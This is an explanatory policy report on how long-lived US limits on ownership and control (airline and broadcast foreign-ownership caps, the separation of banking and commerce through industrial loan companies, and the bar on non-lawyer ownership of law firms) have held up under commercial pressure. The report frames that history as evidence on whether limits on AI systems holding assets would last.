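# Legal limits on ownership and control that lasted decades under commercial pressure, and what they imply for limits on AI holding assets

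## What ownership and control restrictions are, and how to judge whether one has held

Some laws bar certain people or companies from owning or running certain kinds of business. In the United States, foreigners may hold only a limited stake in an airline or a broadcaster, a carmaker or a retailer may not own an ordinary bank, and in most states only lawyers may own a law firm. Each rule blocks profitable deals, yet each has lasted for decades. Lawmakers now have to decide whether to let AI systems that act on their own own, hold or direct assets. Limiting this would also block profitable deals, so the history of the older limits is evidence about whether a limit on AI would last.

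The airline rule is the clearest example. Only a "citizen of the United States" may operate as an American airline, and the U.S. Code (2010) lists what a corporation needs to qualify as a citizen. Citizens must own or control at least 75 percent of the voting interest. The president and at least two-thirds of the directors and other managing officers must be citizens. The company must also be "under the actual control" of citizens. Foreigners can therefore hold at most a quarter of the votes in total, and they may not control the airline even if they stay within that limit.

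### Ownership and control, equity and votes

That definition contains two kinds of rule. An *ownership restriction* limits who may hold shares or profit rights in a business, often by a percentage cap. A *control restriction* limits who may direct the business, whatever shares they hold. For example, the airline's president must be a citizen even if the president owns no stock. The 75 percent requirement combines the two, since it counts shares, but only those that carry votes.

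A share normally gives its holder both a claim on the company's profits and value (equity) and a vote on who runs it. Companies can separate the two by issuing different classes of share. For example, a company could issue 200 Class A shares with one vote each and 800 Class B shares with no votes, all of equal value.

| Holder | Class A shares | Class B shares | Share of equity | Share of votes |
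|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 180 | 0 | 18% | 90% |
| Investor | 20 | 800 | 82% | 10% |

An outside investor might hold 82 percent of a company's equity but only 10 percent of its votes, with the founder holding the other 90 percent of the votes. The investor would receive $820,000 of a $1 million payout but would lose every vote the founder opposed. This investment would be legal under a 25 percent cap on outsiders' votes but not under a 25 percent cap on their equity.

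The airline statute limits foreign votes but not foreign holdings of non-voting stock or foreign lending, according to GAO's *U.S. Airlines* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office. The Department of Transportation, which licenses airlines, adds its own limit in guidance that contemplates total foreign equity of up to 49 percent. The broadcasting statute limits equity as well as votes, so non-voting stock counts toward its limit. For example, Paramount, which owns the CBS network, is trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery with help from three Gulf sovereign wealth funds. Paramount has voting Class A stock and non-voting Class B stock. The Saudi, Emirati and Qatari funds would hold 15.1, 12.8 and 10.6 percent of the equity and no votes, according to *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling* (2026), a notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses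 broadcasters. Bloomberg Law's *Paramount Asks FCC to Bless Foreign Funding in Warner Bros. Deal* (2026) reported that the funds are paying $24 billion for their combined 38.5 percent.

Whether investors can have influence without votes is disputed. Paramount says the funds will have no governance rights. Liccardo (2026), a member of Congress writing to the FCC, put total foreign equity at 49.5 percent and argued that a company so dependent on its largest shareholders is beholden to them. The commission errs towards caution when it works out whether an investor needs approval, treating these funds as if they held votes equal to their equity.

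An *actual control test* addresses this problem by examining, case by case, who really directs a business, instead of only counting votes. Suppose the investor in the table also lends the company most of its working money, on a loan that must be renewed each spring. The votes are still split nine to one, but the founder will call the investor before choosing a new chief executive. The Department of Transportation's *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (2006) describes an inquiry into the totality of circumstances, including an airline's capital structure, management and contracts. Aviation regulators developed the test through their decisions from 1940 onwards, and Congress did not write it into the statute until 2003. Officials told GAO that foreigners with less than 25 percent of the votes could have actual control, while foreigners with nearly 50 percent of all shares might have very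 little.

A numerical cap is easy to check and easy to plan around. Under a 25 percent cap, for example, a lawyer can design a structure that stops at 24.9 percent. An actual control test takes more work to apply and its result is harder to predict, but a company can't pass it through share structure alone. The test also depends heavily on the judgment of the officials who apply it, and they may change their minds.

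### Commercial pressure and its traces

A rule that nobody wants to break will last without any effort, so an old restriction is interesting only if it has faced *commercial pressure*, the profit that people could make if the rule ended. Nobody publishes a figure for that profit, but there is indirect evidence of it.

Applications for exempt charters are one measure of commercial pressure. An *industrial loan company* (ILC) is a state-chartered, federally insured bank that a commercial firm may own without becoming a bank holding company, a status that would confine the firm largely to financial business. The law firm Goodwin counted four new ILCs that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had conditionally approved since January 2026, for Ford, General Motors, Stellantis and the brokerage Edward Jones. Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing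 Specialty Business Models* (2026) lists the conditions, which give a rough idea of the stakes. Ford must put in $1.5 billion of initial capital and General Motors $667 million. The money stays in a bank that the carmaker owns, so neither sum is the price of a charter, but a company that ties up $1.5 billion to get a charter expects to profit from it. When an existing exempt bank is sold, the premium the buyer pays over the value of the bank's net assets would be a cleaner measure.

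Lobbying is another trace, and it shows who supports a restriction and who opposes it. When the Department of Transportation proposed in 2005 to relax its interpretation of "actual control", airlines, unions and trade associations filed about 30 comments, and officials, airline employees and other individuals sent more than 3,000. Delta, United and FedEx supported the change. Continental, US Airways and Alaska opposed it, as did the pilots', flight attendants' and mechanics' unions. So some of the airlines that stood to gain access to foreign capital wanted the restriction kept.

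Commercial pressure on a restriction also changes over time. In 1992 GAO reported that six large American airlines had declared bankruptcy since January 1991, that three had stopped flying, and that several foreign airlines were interested in investing. Officials later told GAO that the Secretary of Transportation's 1991 proposal to raise the cap to 49 percent of votes was a response to the airlines' losses. By 2019 the airlines were profitable. GAO's *U.S. Airlines* found that they were not looking for more capital and that foreign investors had shown little interest. Only one American airline had foreign investment near the 25 percent limit. The cap's survival in the early 1990s is therefore much better evidence of its strength than its survival in the late 2010s.

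Even that reading is uncertain. GAO interviewed 20 hand-picked stakeholders and asked about a 49 percent cap that would leave citizens in control, so the interviews provide little evidence about demand for an airline that a foreigner could run. In 2006 the Department of Transportation believed that its own refusal to let foreign investors take an active role had deterred them. An absence of applicants can mean that investors don't want what the restriction forbids, or that they don't think asking for it is worth the legal fees.

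### How a restriction fails

The obvious way for a restriction to fail is *repeal*, in which the rule-maker deletes it or raises a cap until it stops binding. Repeal can also happen piece by piece. Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules bars non-lawyers from owning law firms and lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers, but each state decides whether to adopt it. Arizona dropped its version in 2021 and began to license *alternative business structures* (ABSs), law firms that non-lawyers may own in whole or in part. It had approved 136 of them by April 2025, according to the law firm Sidley's survey *Private Equity Investment in U.S. Law Firms* (2025).

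*Routine waiver* leaves a rule's text unchanged. The broadcasting statute allows for exceptions, since it bars a foreign stake above one quarter in a station's parent company only if the FCC finds that refusal would serve the public interest. Broadcasters that want to exceed that benchmark file a petition, under a review process that the FCC wrote into its rules in January (FCC, 2026). A rule with a waiver power can still restrict ownership if the regulator sometimes refuses or extracts significant concessions. The rule is in trouble when filing a petition is enough to get approval. On September 17, 2026, FCC staff cleared the Gulf funds' stakes in Paramount and allowed indirect foreign equity of up to 100 percent (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, had asked for a vote of the full commission and did not get one. In May the FCC had opened a petition from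 another broadcaster, Connoisseur Media, for up to 100 percent foreign equity and votes (FCC, 2026). Two petitions are too few to show that waivers have become routine, though the stakes companies now request are strikingly large.

A *workaround* is a lawful structure that complies with a restriction's wording but achieves what the restriction was meant to prevent. In states that keep Rule 5.4, investors use a *management services organization* (MSO). The lawyers keep an entity that practises law and collects the legal fees. The MSO, a separate company owned by the investors, takes over nearly everything else, including staff management, technology, marketing and recruiting, and charges the lawyers a recurring fee. The investors get a return from a law firm without owning one, but it is smaller than ownership would bring because they cannot take a cut of the legal fees. The difference is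 a fair measure of how much force the rule still has.

The last way requires no one to act. A rule can stay in force and be fully obeyed while the activity it was written for moves elsewhere. Political scientists call this drift, which Galvin and Hacker's *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* defines as a change in a policy's outcomes that comes from failing to update its rules as circumstances change. *Litigating Policy Drift* gives the standard example of a minimum wage fixed in dollars, which inflation erodes unless legislators raise it. The equivalent for an ownership restriction is *growth outside its scope*. Paramount needed the FCC's permission because it owns broadcast stations. A company that reached the same audience only by streaming would hold no broadcast licence, so the cap would not apply to it.

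Officials can also reinterpret a rule's vaguer words, which Galvin and Hacker class separately as conversion. The 2005 airline proposal was an attempt at this. It would have left the statute unchanged but given foreign investors from certain countries a say in an airline's commercial decisions, while citizens kept control of safety, security and military airlift. The department withdrew the proposal, which would have worked much like a waiver for a whole class of investors.

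### When a restriction has held

Three of these failures leave the text of the law unchanged, so a statute's age is weak evidence that its restriction has held. A restriction has held if it still changes who owns or directs the business. In *Policy Dynamics*, Weible distinguishes "rules-in-form", the written policies, from "rules-in-use", what officials and others regularly do.

The test requires comparing a business's owners with those it would have without the rule, which nobody can observe directly, though some events come close. When Virgin America applied to fly in the United States, the Department of Transportation found in 2006 that the British-controlled Virgin Group actually controlled the airline. Virgin America reorganised its ownership, governance and management, and received its certificate about five months later. In that case, the rule visibly changed who directed a company.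 Nissan's withdrawal of its ILC application in August 2026 isn't similar evidence, because the company cited the project's scope, timing and requirements and a difficult fiscal year, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Nissan pulls ILC application*. The Paramount case is harder to interpret. The Gulf funds took shares without votes, which might be the result of a working restriction, but the Ellison family may have wanted to keep the votes anyway.

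Whether a restriction has held is often a matter of degree. The separation of banking and commerce was supposed to prevent a company like Ford from owning an insured bank, and Ford may now set one up. But the rule still limits what kind of bank a carmaker can own. A large industrial loan company (ILC) may not take demand deposits (ordinary checking accounts), and the FDIC's rules keep a commercial parent's representatives to less than half of the ILC's board. The bank that the FDIC (2026) approved for Stellantis will mainly buy car loans from the company's dealers. American Banker's *FDIC clears way for Stellantis ILC charter* reports that banking experts see no serious competitive threat in this sort of lending. It describes the banking industry's opposition as fairly muted and attributes that to more urgent issues elsewhere.

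The judgment of whether a restriction has held can also change while its text stays the same. The FDIC's *Parent Companies of Industrial Banks and Industrial Loan Companies* notes that credit card banks, like ILCs, are exempt from the legal definition of a "bank" that triggers the separation. No newcomer used that exemption for two decades, until federal regulators conditionally approved a charter for the card issuer Mission Lane in September 2026 (Lucy, 2026, *OCC approves first CEBA credit card bank in 20 years*).

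| Restriction | Start | Rule | Main challenge | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and commerce | 1956 | A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company, with limits on its other business | Exempt charters, above all ILCs | In force; four new ILCs conditionally approved by June, three of them for carmakers |
| Law firms | 1983 as Model Rule 5.4; similar bar rules are older | Only lawyers may own a law firm or share its legal fees, with narrow exceptions | MSOs, and Arizona's ABS licences | In force in most states; gone in Arizona |
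| Airlines | 1926 and 1938 | Citizens hold at least 75% of votes, most senior posts and actual control | Proposals in 1991, 2003 and 2018 to let foreigners hold 49% of votes | Cap and control test both in force |
| Broadcasters | 1934 | Foreigners hold at most 20% of a station's licensee or 25% of its American parent, unless the FCC allows more | Petitions to exceed the limits | In force as a trigger for review; up to 100% foreign equity cleared for Paramount |

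All four restrictions survive, at least on paper, but those that collapsed need the same scrutiny. If we studied only survivors, any feature they happened to share would look like the reason they lasted. For example, each of the four might have a well-organised group that profits from keeping it, but that would not explain why they lasted if the restrictions that collapsed had such groups too.

Airlines offer a small example of what the comparison can do. Canada used to cap foreigners at 25 percent of an airline's votes, as the United States still does. In 2018 Canada raised its cap to 49 percent, with a limit of 25 percent for any single foreign investor, and in the same year an American bill for a 49 percent cap died in committee. Nationality limits are commonly explained as a requirement of air treaties. ICAO's *Compilation of Information on Air Carriers' Ownership* (2025), from the United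 Nations' aviation agency, describes as traditional the treaty clauses that require an airline's own country or its nationals to keep "substantial ownership and effective control". Such a clause gives a country a reason not to sell a majority of its airline to foreigners, but it does not explain why the United States stayed at 25 percent when Canada went to 49.

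## The separation of banking and commerce in the United States

Commercial firms have found four ways around the rule that keeps them from owning banks. Congress closed three of them, in 1970, 1987 and 1999, and each time let existing owners keep at least part of what they had. The fourth, the industrial loan company (ILC), is still open, and three carmakers won approval to use it in 2026.

### How the rule works

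Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, any company, whatever its industry, becomes a *bank holding company* if it controls a bank. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), a rule on what counts as control, lists the requirements that come with that status: examinations, regular financial reports, capital requirements, a duty to support the bank if it gets into trouble, and limits on the company's dealings with the bank and on its other business. The limits on other business keep retailers out, because a supermarket chain would have to stop selling groceries to own a bank.

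The Federal Reserve says the act has two purposes. The first is to ensure that whoever controls a bank has the money and competence to run it safely. The second is to separate banking from commerce by keeping commercial interests from controlling banks and restricting the other businesses that banking groups may enter.

The separation therefore depends on what "control" means. A company controls a bank if it holds 25 percent or more of any class of the bank's voting shares, controls the election of a majority of its directors, or exercises a "controlling influence" over its management or policies. The last is a test of actual control, like the one for airlines. Congress added it in 1970 because a company could keep its stake just below 25 percent and still direct the bank.

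The Federal Reserve has read "controlling influence" broadly. It has found such influence even where an investor could not decide the outcome of any significant matter, and a federal appeals court wrote in 1997 that control required only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". When the Federal Reserve proposed its current rule in 2019, several commenters argued that Congress had meant to cover only stronger influence and that a low threshold kept useful investment out of banks. The Federal Reserve answered that its practice fitted the statute and largely kept its approach.

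### What a retailer can buy

The Federal Reserve's 2020 rule turned decades of case-by-case practice into presumptions. The more votes an investor holds, the fewer other ties it may have to the bank before the Federal Reserve presumes that it controls the bank. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* (2020), a law firm's guide for clients, reprints the thresholds.

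Suppose a supermarket chain wants to invest in a bank with twelve directors and $500 million in annual revenue. The chain also wants the bank to issue its store credit card.

| Chain's share of votes | Board seats it may fill | Revenue the bank may earn from the card | Result if the chain stays within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 5 of 12 | No limit | Presumed not to control the bank |
| 14.9% | 2 of 12 | Under $25 million | No presumption either way |
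| 24.9% | 2 of 12, but not the chair | Under $10 million | No presumption either way |
| 25% | Any number | Any amount | Controls the bank under the act |

With a 4.9 percent stake, the chain may name less than half of the bank's board and do unlimited business with the bank, but it may not have a contract to manage it. With 14.9 percent, the chain may name less than a quarter of the board, and the card arrangement must be on market terms and bring in less than 5 percent of the bank's revenue. One of the chain's employees may also work for the bank, but not as its chief executive. With 24.9 percent, no employee may work for both, no director named by the chain may chair the bank's board, and the card must bring in less than 2 percent of the bank's revenue.

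The chain could also add non-voting shares, as long as its total equity stays below one third. If it buys another tenth of a percentage point and reaches 25 percent of the votes, it becomes a bank holding company, even if it names no directors and does no business with the bank.

A retailer usually wants a bank as a partner to serve its own customers, and the rule makes it give up that business as it gains votes. A purely financial investor loses little under the same limits. The rule is better targeted than a simple cap on shares because it restricts the combination of influence and commercial use that the act was meant to prevent.

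It is also easier to plan around than it used to be. Before 2020, investors often had to negotiate individual promises to stay passive, a system Morrison Foerster called a patchwork. The Federal Reserve can still find a controlling influence when an investor has stayed within every limit, but it has said it doesn't generally expect to. The rule took effect on September 30, 2020, after the Federal Reserve delayed it by six months.

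### The gaps that Congress closed

The 1956 act applied only to companies that controlled two or more banks, so a company with a single bank could also own any other business. In the late 1960s, many of the largest banks set up one-bank holding companies to expand into other fields. Congress extended the act to these companies in 1970 but let them continue some businesses they had been in since mid-1968.

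The next gap came from the definition of a bank. After 1970, the act covered an institution only if it accepted demand deposits and made commercial loans. An institution that gave up either fell outside the act, even if it had federal deposit insurance and looked like a bank to its customers. In 1980 a subsidiary of the conglomerate Gulf & Western bought a small California bank that sold off its commercial loans. Other commercial and financial firms followed, and these institutions became known as *nonbank banks*.

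The Federal Reserve tried to close this gap itself. In 1984 it redefined "demand deposits" by regulation to include interest-bearing accounts that worked like checking accounts, and "commercial loans" to include several other ways of supplying money to businesses. The Supreme Court struck down the new definitions in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial* (1986), holding unanimously that Congress had defined a bank in specific terms and that only Congress could change them.

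Congress wrote the control test as a broad standard, "controlling influence", so the Federal Reserve could respond to new share structures for half a century without asking for new legislation. But the definition of a bank was a checklist, and companies could escape it by dropping one item without the regulator being able to stop them.

The next year, Congress passed the Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987, which redefined a bank to include almost any institution with federal deposit insurance, with listed exceptions. A grandfather clause let companies that had owned a nonbank bank on March 5, 1987 keep it, but the bank's assets could grow by no more than 7 percent a year and it could not enter new lines of business. The growth limit was an important part of the bargain because without it, the existing owners would have held a permanent and expanding privilege that no newcomer could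 obtain.

Savings and loan associations, or *thrifts*, gave commercial companies another way to own a deposit-taking institution. Thrifts lend mainly for housing, and a different statute governs their owners. A company that owned only one thrift could be in any other business. Walmart tried to buy a thrift in Oklahoma in 1999, while Congress was debating the bill that became the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The Act barred commercial companies from acquiring thrifts unless they had applied by May 4, 1999. Existing owners could keep their thrifts but could not sell them to another commercial firm.

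The same act ended the separation of commercial banking from investment banking. Congress was deregulating finance, yet it tightened the separation of banking from commerce. The 1999 act is therefore better evidence of the rule's political strength than the acts of 1970 or 1987.

### Industrial loan companies and Walmart

ILCs began in the early twentieth century as small lenders to factory workers, miners and others whom ordinary banks did not serve. States later let them take deposits, and they became eligible for federal deposit insurance. By 1987 the largest had about $410 million in assets and the average one less than $45 million, according to a 2025 letter from Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, two Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. Congress included ILCs among the 1987 act's exceptions.

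Goodwin sets out two main conditions for the exemption. The ILC must be chartered in a state that, on March 5, 1987, required such companies to have federal deposit insurance or was considering a law that would. It must also either hold no more than $100 million in assets or refuse demand deposits. Refusing demand deposits restricts an ILC less than it seems to, because it can still offer consumers a *negotiable order of withdrawal* account, which pays interest and lets them write checks but does not legally count as a demand deposit.

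Neither condition concerns the parent company, so an ILC's owner may be in any business, including selling cars or groceries, unless state law prohibits it. California limits ILC owners to financial activities, but Utah does not, and most commercially owned ILCs have their headquarters there.

Congress also set no growth limit for an ILC that does not accept demand deposits. By the senators' figures, ILC assets grew by nearly 5,000 percent between 1987 and 2006, to more than $200 billion. Under the 7 percent limit that applied to nonbank banks, those assets would have less than quadrupled. In 1987 Congress restrained the institutions that were already causing trouble but overlooked ILCs, a category that was then tiny and later became the main gap.

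In July 2005 Walmart applied for deposit insurance for an industrial loan company (ILC) in Utah. It said it wanted the bank to process card and check payments from its own stores. Competitors and the banking industry feared Walmart would go much further and compete without the supervision that other bank owners had to accept. Home Depot added to the alarm in 2006 by agreeing to buy an existing ILC.

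The FDIC responded by imposing a six-month moratorium on all ILC applications on July 28, 2006, which it then extended by a year for commercial owners. Walmart withdrew in March 2007 and Home Depot in January 2008. In 2010 Congress imposed a three-year moratorium of its own. After it expired, several companies applied and later withdrew, and the FDIC approved no new ILC until 2020.

For more than a decade, the regulator would not approve applications, although no official ever ruled that Walmart was ineligible and Congress never removed the exemption that made it eligible. Walmart's case was unusual mainly because of the company's size. Target, another large retailer, already owned an ILC, as did BMW and Toyota.

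The delay had a large effect on the industry. When the senators wrote in October 2025, there were 23 ILCs with $247.4 billion in assets. Their assets had grown by less than a quarter since 2006, while consumer prices had risen by more than half. Some of the largest ILC owners also left during the financial crisis, when Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies to get access to government help. ILCs now hold about 1 percent of the assets of all insured American banks.

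The FDIC resumed approving ILCs in March 2020, starting with those of the payments company Square and the student-loan company Nelnet. Both companies are mainly financial businesses. Later that year it adopted standard requirements for ILC parents in its rules. Besides accepting the limit on its board seats, a parent must let the FDIC examine it and must support the ILC's capital and liquidity. The only approval under the Biden administration, in 2024, went to Thrivent, a financial organisation for Lutherans.

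### The approvals of 2026

On January 22, 2026, the FDIC approved deposit insurance for Ford and General Motors. It approved Edward Jones on February 27 and Stellantis on May 14. Lawson and Mangulabnan (2026), writing for S&P Global, counted seven ILC applications in the first year of the second Trump administration, the most since the financial crisis. They also reported that Ford's application had been pending for 1,280 days and that GM had first applied in December 2020, withdrawn in June 2024 and refiled in January 2025. Edward Jones first filed in July 2020 and withdrew in October 2022 after discussions with the FDIC, according to American Banker's *Edward Jones gets green light to launch industrial bank*. Applicants for national bank and trust charters under the same administration waited 150 days on average.

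The FDIC's order for Ford, *Application for Federal Deposit Insurance*, contains 25 conditions. One requires a leverage ratio of at least 15 percent, or $15 of the owners' money for every $100 of the bank's assets. The orders for GM and Stellantis impose the same ratio. By comparison, federal regulators lowered the ratio in a simplified regime for community banks from 9 percent to 8 percent in April 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026). Ford's initial capital of $1.5 billion can support $10 billion of assets at 15 percent, but could support almost $19 billion at 8 percent.

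Several other conditions separate the bank from the carmaker. A majority of the bank's directors must be independent of Ford. The bank must keep its own records and set its own policies, and it needs FDIC approval for any new contract for Ford to supply services material to its operations. It may not pay dividends in its first three years without permission. It must give the FDIC 60 days' notice of any major departure from its business plan and may proceed only if the FDIC does not object. GM's order is similar and also requires GM's bank to build and test its own system for credit decisions before it opens.

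These conditions still leave the banks closely tied to their parents' business. Ford's bank will mainly buy instalment and lease contracts from Ford dealers. Federal law limits a bank's transactions with its affiliates, but the FDIC explained that these purchases won't count toward the limit when the dealer is independent and doesn't borrow from a Ford company to stock its showroom. A bank can therefore finance large numbers of its parent's car sales without reaching the limit.

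The FDIC made applying easier on August 10, when it said it would give qualified applicants for new banks a contingent approval within 120 days and then a year to organise the bank (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants*). If commercial firms get the same timetable, the long waits that discouraged earlier applicants will largely disappear. Nissan dropped out two weeks after the announcement, citing its own circumstances. *New Bank Applications and Approvals*, a list from the National Association of Industrial Bankers, the industry's trade association, showed PayPal and the lender Affirm as pending in June.

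Mission Lane's credit card bank uses another of the 1987 act's exceptions. Lucy reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, approved the bank. So two of the act's exceptions came back into use within a year, each through a different agency.

### The arguments over the separation

Supporters of the separation worry about conflicts of interest. A bank owned by a commercial company could lend to its parent at low rates, refuse loans to the parent's competitors, or buy the parent's failing assets. In the senators' example, a bank owned by GM would finance only GM cars, so a customer who liked the bank's rates but preferred a Ford would have to borrow elsewhere.

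This example is weaker than it looks because GM already has a finance company to help sell its cars, and a customer who wants a Ford loses nothing when that company gains a bank. The risk that GM would dump bad assets on the bank is more serious, because insured depositors would supply the money. The FDIC's conditions on independent directors and contracts with the parent address that risk, but they depend on examiners noticing a bad deal in time.

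The *public safety net* is a stronger argument. Deposit insurance lets a bank borrow cheaply because savers know the government stands behind it. If Ford's bank grew to $10 billion of assets, with $8.5 billion of deposits, Ford would save $85 million a year for each percentage point by which the interest rate on those deposits was lower than the rate on its bonds. O'Callaghan (2026), in *FDIC Conditionally Approves Ford Credit Industrial Bank*, presented the charter as a way to offer a wider range of banking services, and the Ford Credit chief executive said in the same announcement that it would lower the company's cost of funding over time. The senators reply that shareholders and executives may keep the savings while taxpayers carry the risk.

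Ford's own finances add to the concern. Americans for Financial Reform (2022), an advocacy group, pointed out that without its finance arm's earnings, Ford would have lost money in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and would have needed outside money to pay its dividends every year from 2016 to 2020. A parent in that position has a strong reason to draw on its bank in a bad year. The order's limit on dividends would prevent this for three years. After that, the main protection is the 15 percent ratio, which has no end date.

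The last major argument is that a technology platform or a national retailer with a bank could concentrate power. It could combine its customers' payment records with everything else it knows about them, and use its market position to squeeze competitors. The capital conditions do not address this risk, since a very well capitalised bank would make such a company more powerful. But there is no evidence from experience, because no company of that kind has obtained an ILC since Walmart tried. The Japanese technology company Rakuten has applied and withdrawn several times.

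Opponents of the separation say it protects banks from competition. AFSA's *FDIC Approves Industrial Bank Applications* (2026), a statement from the finance companies' trade group, called the Ford and GM approvals a step forward for innovation and competition. Valerie Song of the consultancy Klaros told Banking Dive, a trade publication, that ILCs give consumers more options. Another argument is fairness. Ford runs two banks in Europe. In the United States, BMW and Toyota already own ILCs, so the long freeze on approvals left the American carmakers without a source of funding that their foreign competitors had.

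The record of ILCs in the financial crisis looks good but is inconclusive, because the count of failures leaves out rescues. Two small ILCs failed, according to research that the senators cite, while more than 400 insured banks and thrifts failed across the country. General Electric and Target closed their ILCs voluntarily. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley aren't in the count because they converted to bank holding companies.

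The senators' main example of the danger is GMAC, which General Motors founded in 1919 to finance its customers and which needed a bailout of about $17 billion. They describe GMAC as an industrial bank, but it was a finance company that owned one. It had also become a huge mortgage lender, with about $135 billion of mortgage assets in the mid-2000s, and GM had sold a majority of it in 2006. The case shows that a carmaker's lending arm can grow into something dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that lending to car buyers is dangerous. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were financial firms, so their cases provide no evidence about commercial ownership.

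In 2006 GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded more cautiously that industrial loan companies (ILCs) within a larger group may pose more risk to the insurance fund than other insured banks do, because no federal agency supervises the whole group. This concern is about supervision, and the FDIC has partly addressed it by requiring parent companies to accept examination. In its orders for Ford and GM, the FDIC acknowledged that the parents remain outside consolidated federal supervision.

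### Whether the rule is failing

The FDIC and the carmakers can reasonably argue that the exemption is working as Congress wrote it. The statute allows commercial firms to own ILCs. It also lists seven factors for the FDIC to weigh in an application for deposit insurance, including capital, management, risk to the insurance fund and the needs of the community, and none of them is whether the parent is a commercial firm. On this view, the moratorium years were the anomaly. Max Bonici, a lawyer whom Lawson and Mangulabnan interviewed, noted that the new banks closely resemble those that BMW and Toyota already have, and wondered whether the FDIC had really changed.

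Community bankers see the exemption itself as the failure. The Independent Community Bankers of America, or ICBA (2026), responded to the Stellantis approval by saying that any company that wants a bank should follow the same rules as everyone else. In its earlier letter against Ford, ICBA wrote that it had consistently opposed both the charter and the ownership of insured banks by non-financial firms.

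The bankers' objections also reflect their own interests. In April, ICBA and 38 state associations asked the FDIC to reconsider its decision on Edward Jones, because the firm's more than 16,000 offices could act as bank branches and draw deposits away from community banks. But Edward Jones is a brokerage, so its bank does not mix banking with commerce as Ford's does, and the complaint is about competition for deposits. This doesn't make the bankers wrong about commercial firms, but it suggests that they would fight many applicants whether or not the separation of banking and commerce was at stake.

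Banks opposed the carmakers less strongly, and in January they had several other worries. American Banker's *ILCs rankle banks, but other priorities mute opposition* mentions a proposed 10 percent cap on credit card interest, cryptocurrency, and investigations into whether banks had unfairly closed customers' accounts. Todd Baker, a Columbia University fellow and consultant, told the publication that there was much greater concern about companies like Walmart or Amazon. A restriction that depends on an industry to defend it is weaker when that industry is busy with other issues.

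Goodwin compared the FDIC's recent terms with those it imposed on ILC applicants in 2008 and found them similar, except that the newer ones don't limit the parent company's activities. The FDIC has therefore dropped the term that kept banking and commerce apart, while keeping those that protect the insurance fund. American Banker reported that in July 2025 the FDIC also withdrew a rule on ILC applications that it had proposed under the Biden administration.

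The separation still holds for ordinary banks. For ILCs, it had depended since 2006 mostly on the reluctance of regulators, supported for three years by an act of Congress, and regulators are no longer reluctant. The amounts are still small. At a 15 percent capital ratio, the initial capital of Ford's and GM's banks together could support about $14 billion of assets, which would add roughly 6 percent to the ILC industry. Approval for a company like Walmart or Amazon would be a much clearer sign that the separation had failed. Pignanelli (2026), in *Not every company that wants a bank charter ought to get one*, supports the ILC charter but argues that only companies that can meet rigorous requirements should have it. A large retailer with plenty of capital might well meet them.

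### Stablecoins

Congress recently had to decide whether to extend the separation to *stablecoins*, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually one dollar. Issuers take in dollars and owe them back on request, so a stablecoin from a large retailer would work much like a deposit at a bank owned by that retailer.

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, bars a publicly traded company that is not mainly financial from issuing stablecoins unless a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC agrees unanimously. The committee must find that the company's stablecoin would not pose a material risk to the banking system, financial stability or the deposit insurance fund. It must also find that the company will obey limits on how it uses customers' transaction data and will not force customers to buy one product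 to get another.

This is a waiver system, but a company needs three officials to agree, whereas the FDIC alone can approve insurance for an ILC. The data and tying conditions also deal directly with concentrated power, which the ILC conditions barely address. Congress adopted the barrier in an act that, in Baker's account, the bank lobby violently opposed, so bankers' influence can't be the whole reason for it.

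However, the protection depends on who holds the three offices. A president who wanted a particular retailer to issue a stablecoin could appoint people who would agree, though the terms of the Federal Reserve's leaders might slow this down. The unanimous vote requirement also applies only to publicly traded companies, so it would not require a large American technology company that stayed private to get the committee's permission.

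## The ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms

The rule that only lawyers may own a law firm binds individual lawyers, who can lose the right to practise if they break it, and each state's highest court decides whether to keep it. The separation of banking and commerce, by contrast, binds companies, and a single federal agency can approve the exemptions that carmakers want. Reformers tried and failed to loosen or overturn the law firm rule in 1983, 2000, 2012 and 2017. Arizona abolished its version in 2021. In other states, investors now profit from law firms without owning them.

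### What the rule forbids and who enforces it

Rule 5.4 restricts control of law firms as well as banning outside ownership and fee-sharing. According to Teuton's *One Small Step and a Giant Leap*, the rule bars a lawyer from forming a partnership with a non-lawyer if any of the partnership's work is the practice of law. It also bars a lawyer from practising in a for-profit firm if a non-lawyer owns any interest in it, serves as a director or officer, or has the right to direct a lawyer's professional judgment.

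The rule therefore permits no outside stake, so investors cannot hold a stake just below the limit, as they can under the airline cap.

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a private body, so its model rules bind lawyers only in states whose highest court has adopted them. Almost all have adopted the ban on non-lawyer ownership. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.4* (2015) opens with the ban on sharing fees with non-lawyers and then lists narrow exceptions. A lawyer who breaks the rule faces professional discipline, from a reprimand to suspension or disbarment (loss of the licence to practise).

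The risk of disbarment makes an investor's offer hard to accept. Suppose a partner earns $400,000 a year, would earn $150,000 outside the law, and plans to work for another 20 years. Disbarment would cost her $5 million, ignoring interest. If the investor's offer would make her $500,000 better off, a 10 percent chance of disbarment would cancel the gain. A violation may lead only to lighter discipline, but she could still lose most of her clients during a long suspension.

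The rule forbids lawyers from selling a share of their firm to an outsider and from practising in a firm that has an outside owner, so a sale puts every lawyer's licence at risk. An investor who wants to buy into a firm of 100 lawyers risks only money, but needs all 100 to risk their licences, including junior lawyers who would get none of the purchase price.

The threat works best against deals that plainly break the rule. Disciplinary authorities rely heavily on complaints, and few clients know who finances their lawyer. If a reputable adviser tells the partner that a structure complies, she may lower her estimate of the risk from 10 percent to almost nothing and begin to find the same $500,000 attractive.

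### Four failed challenges

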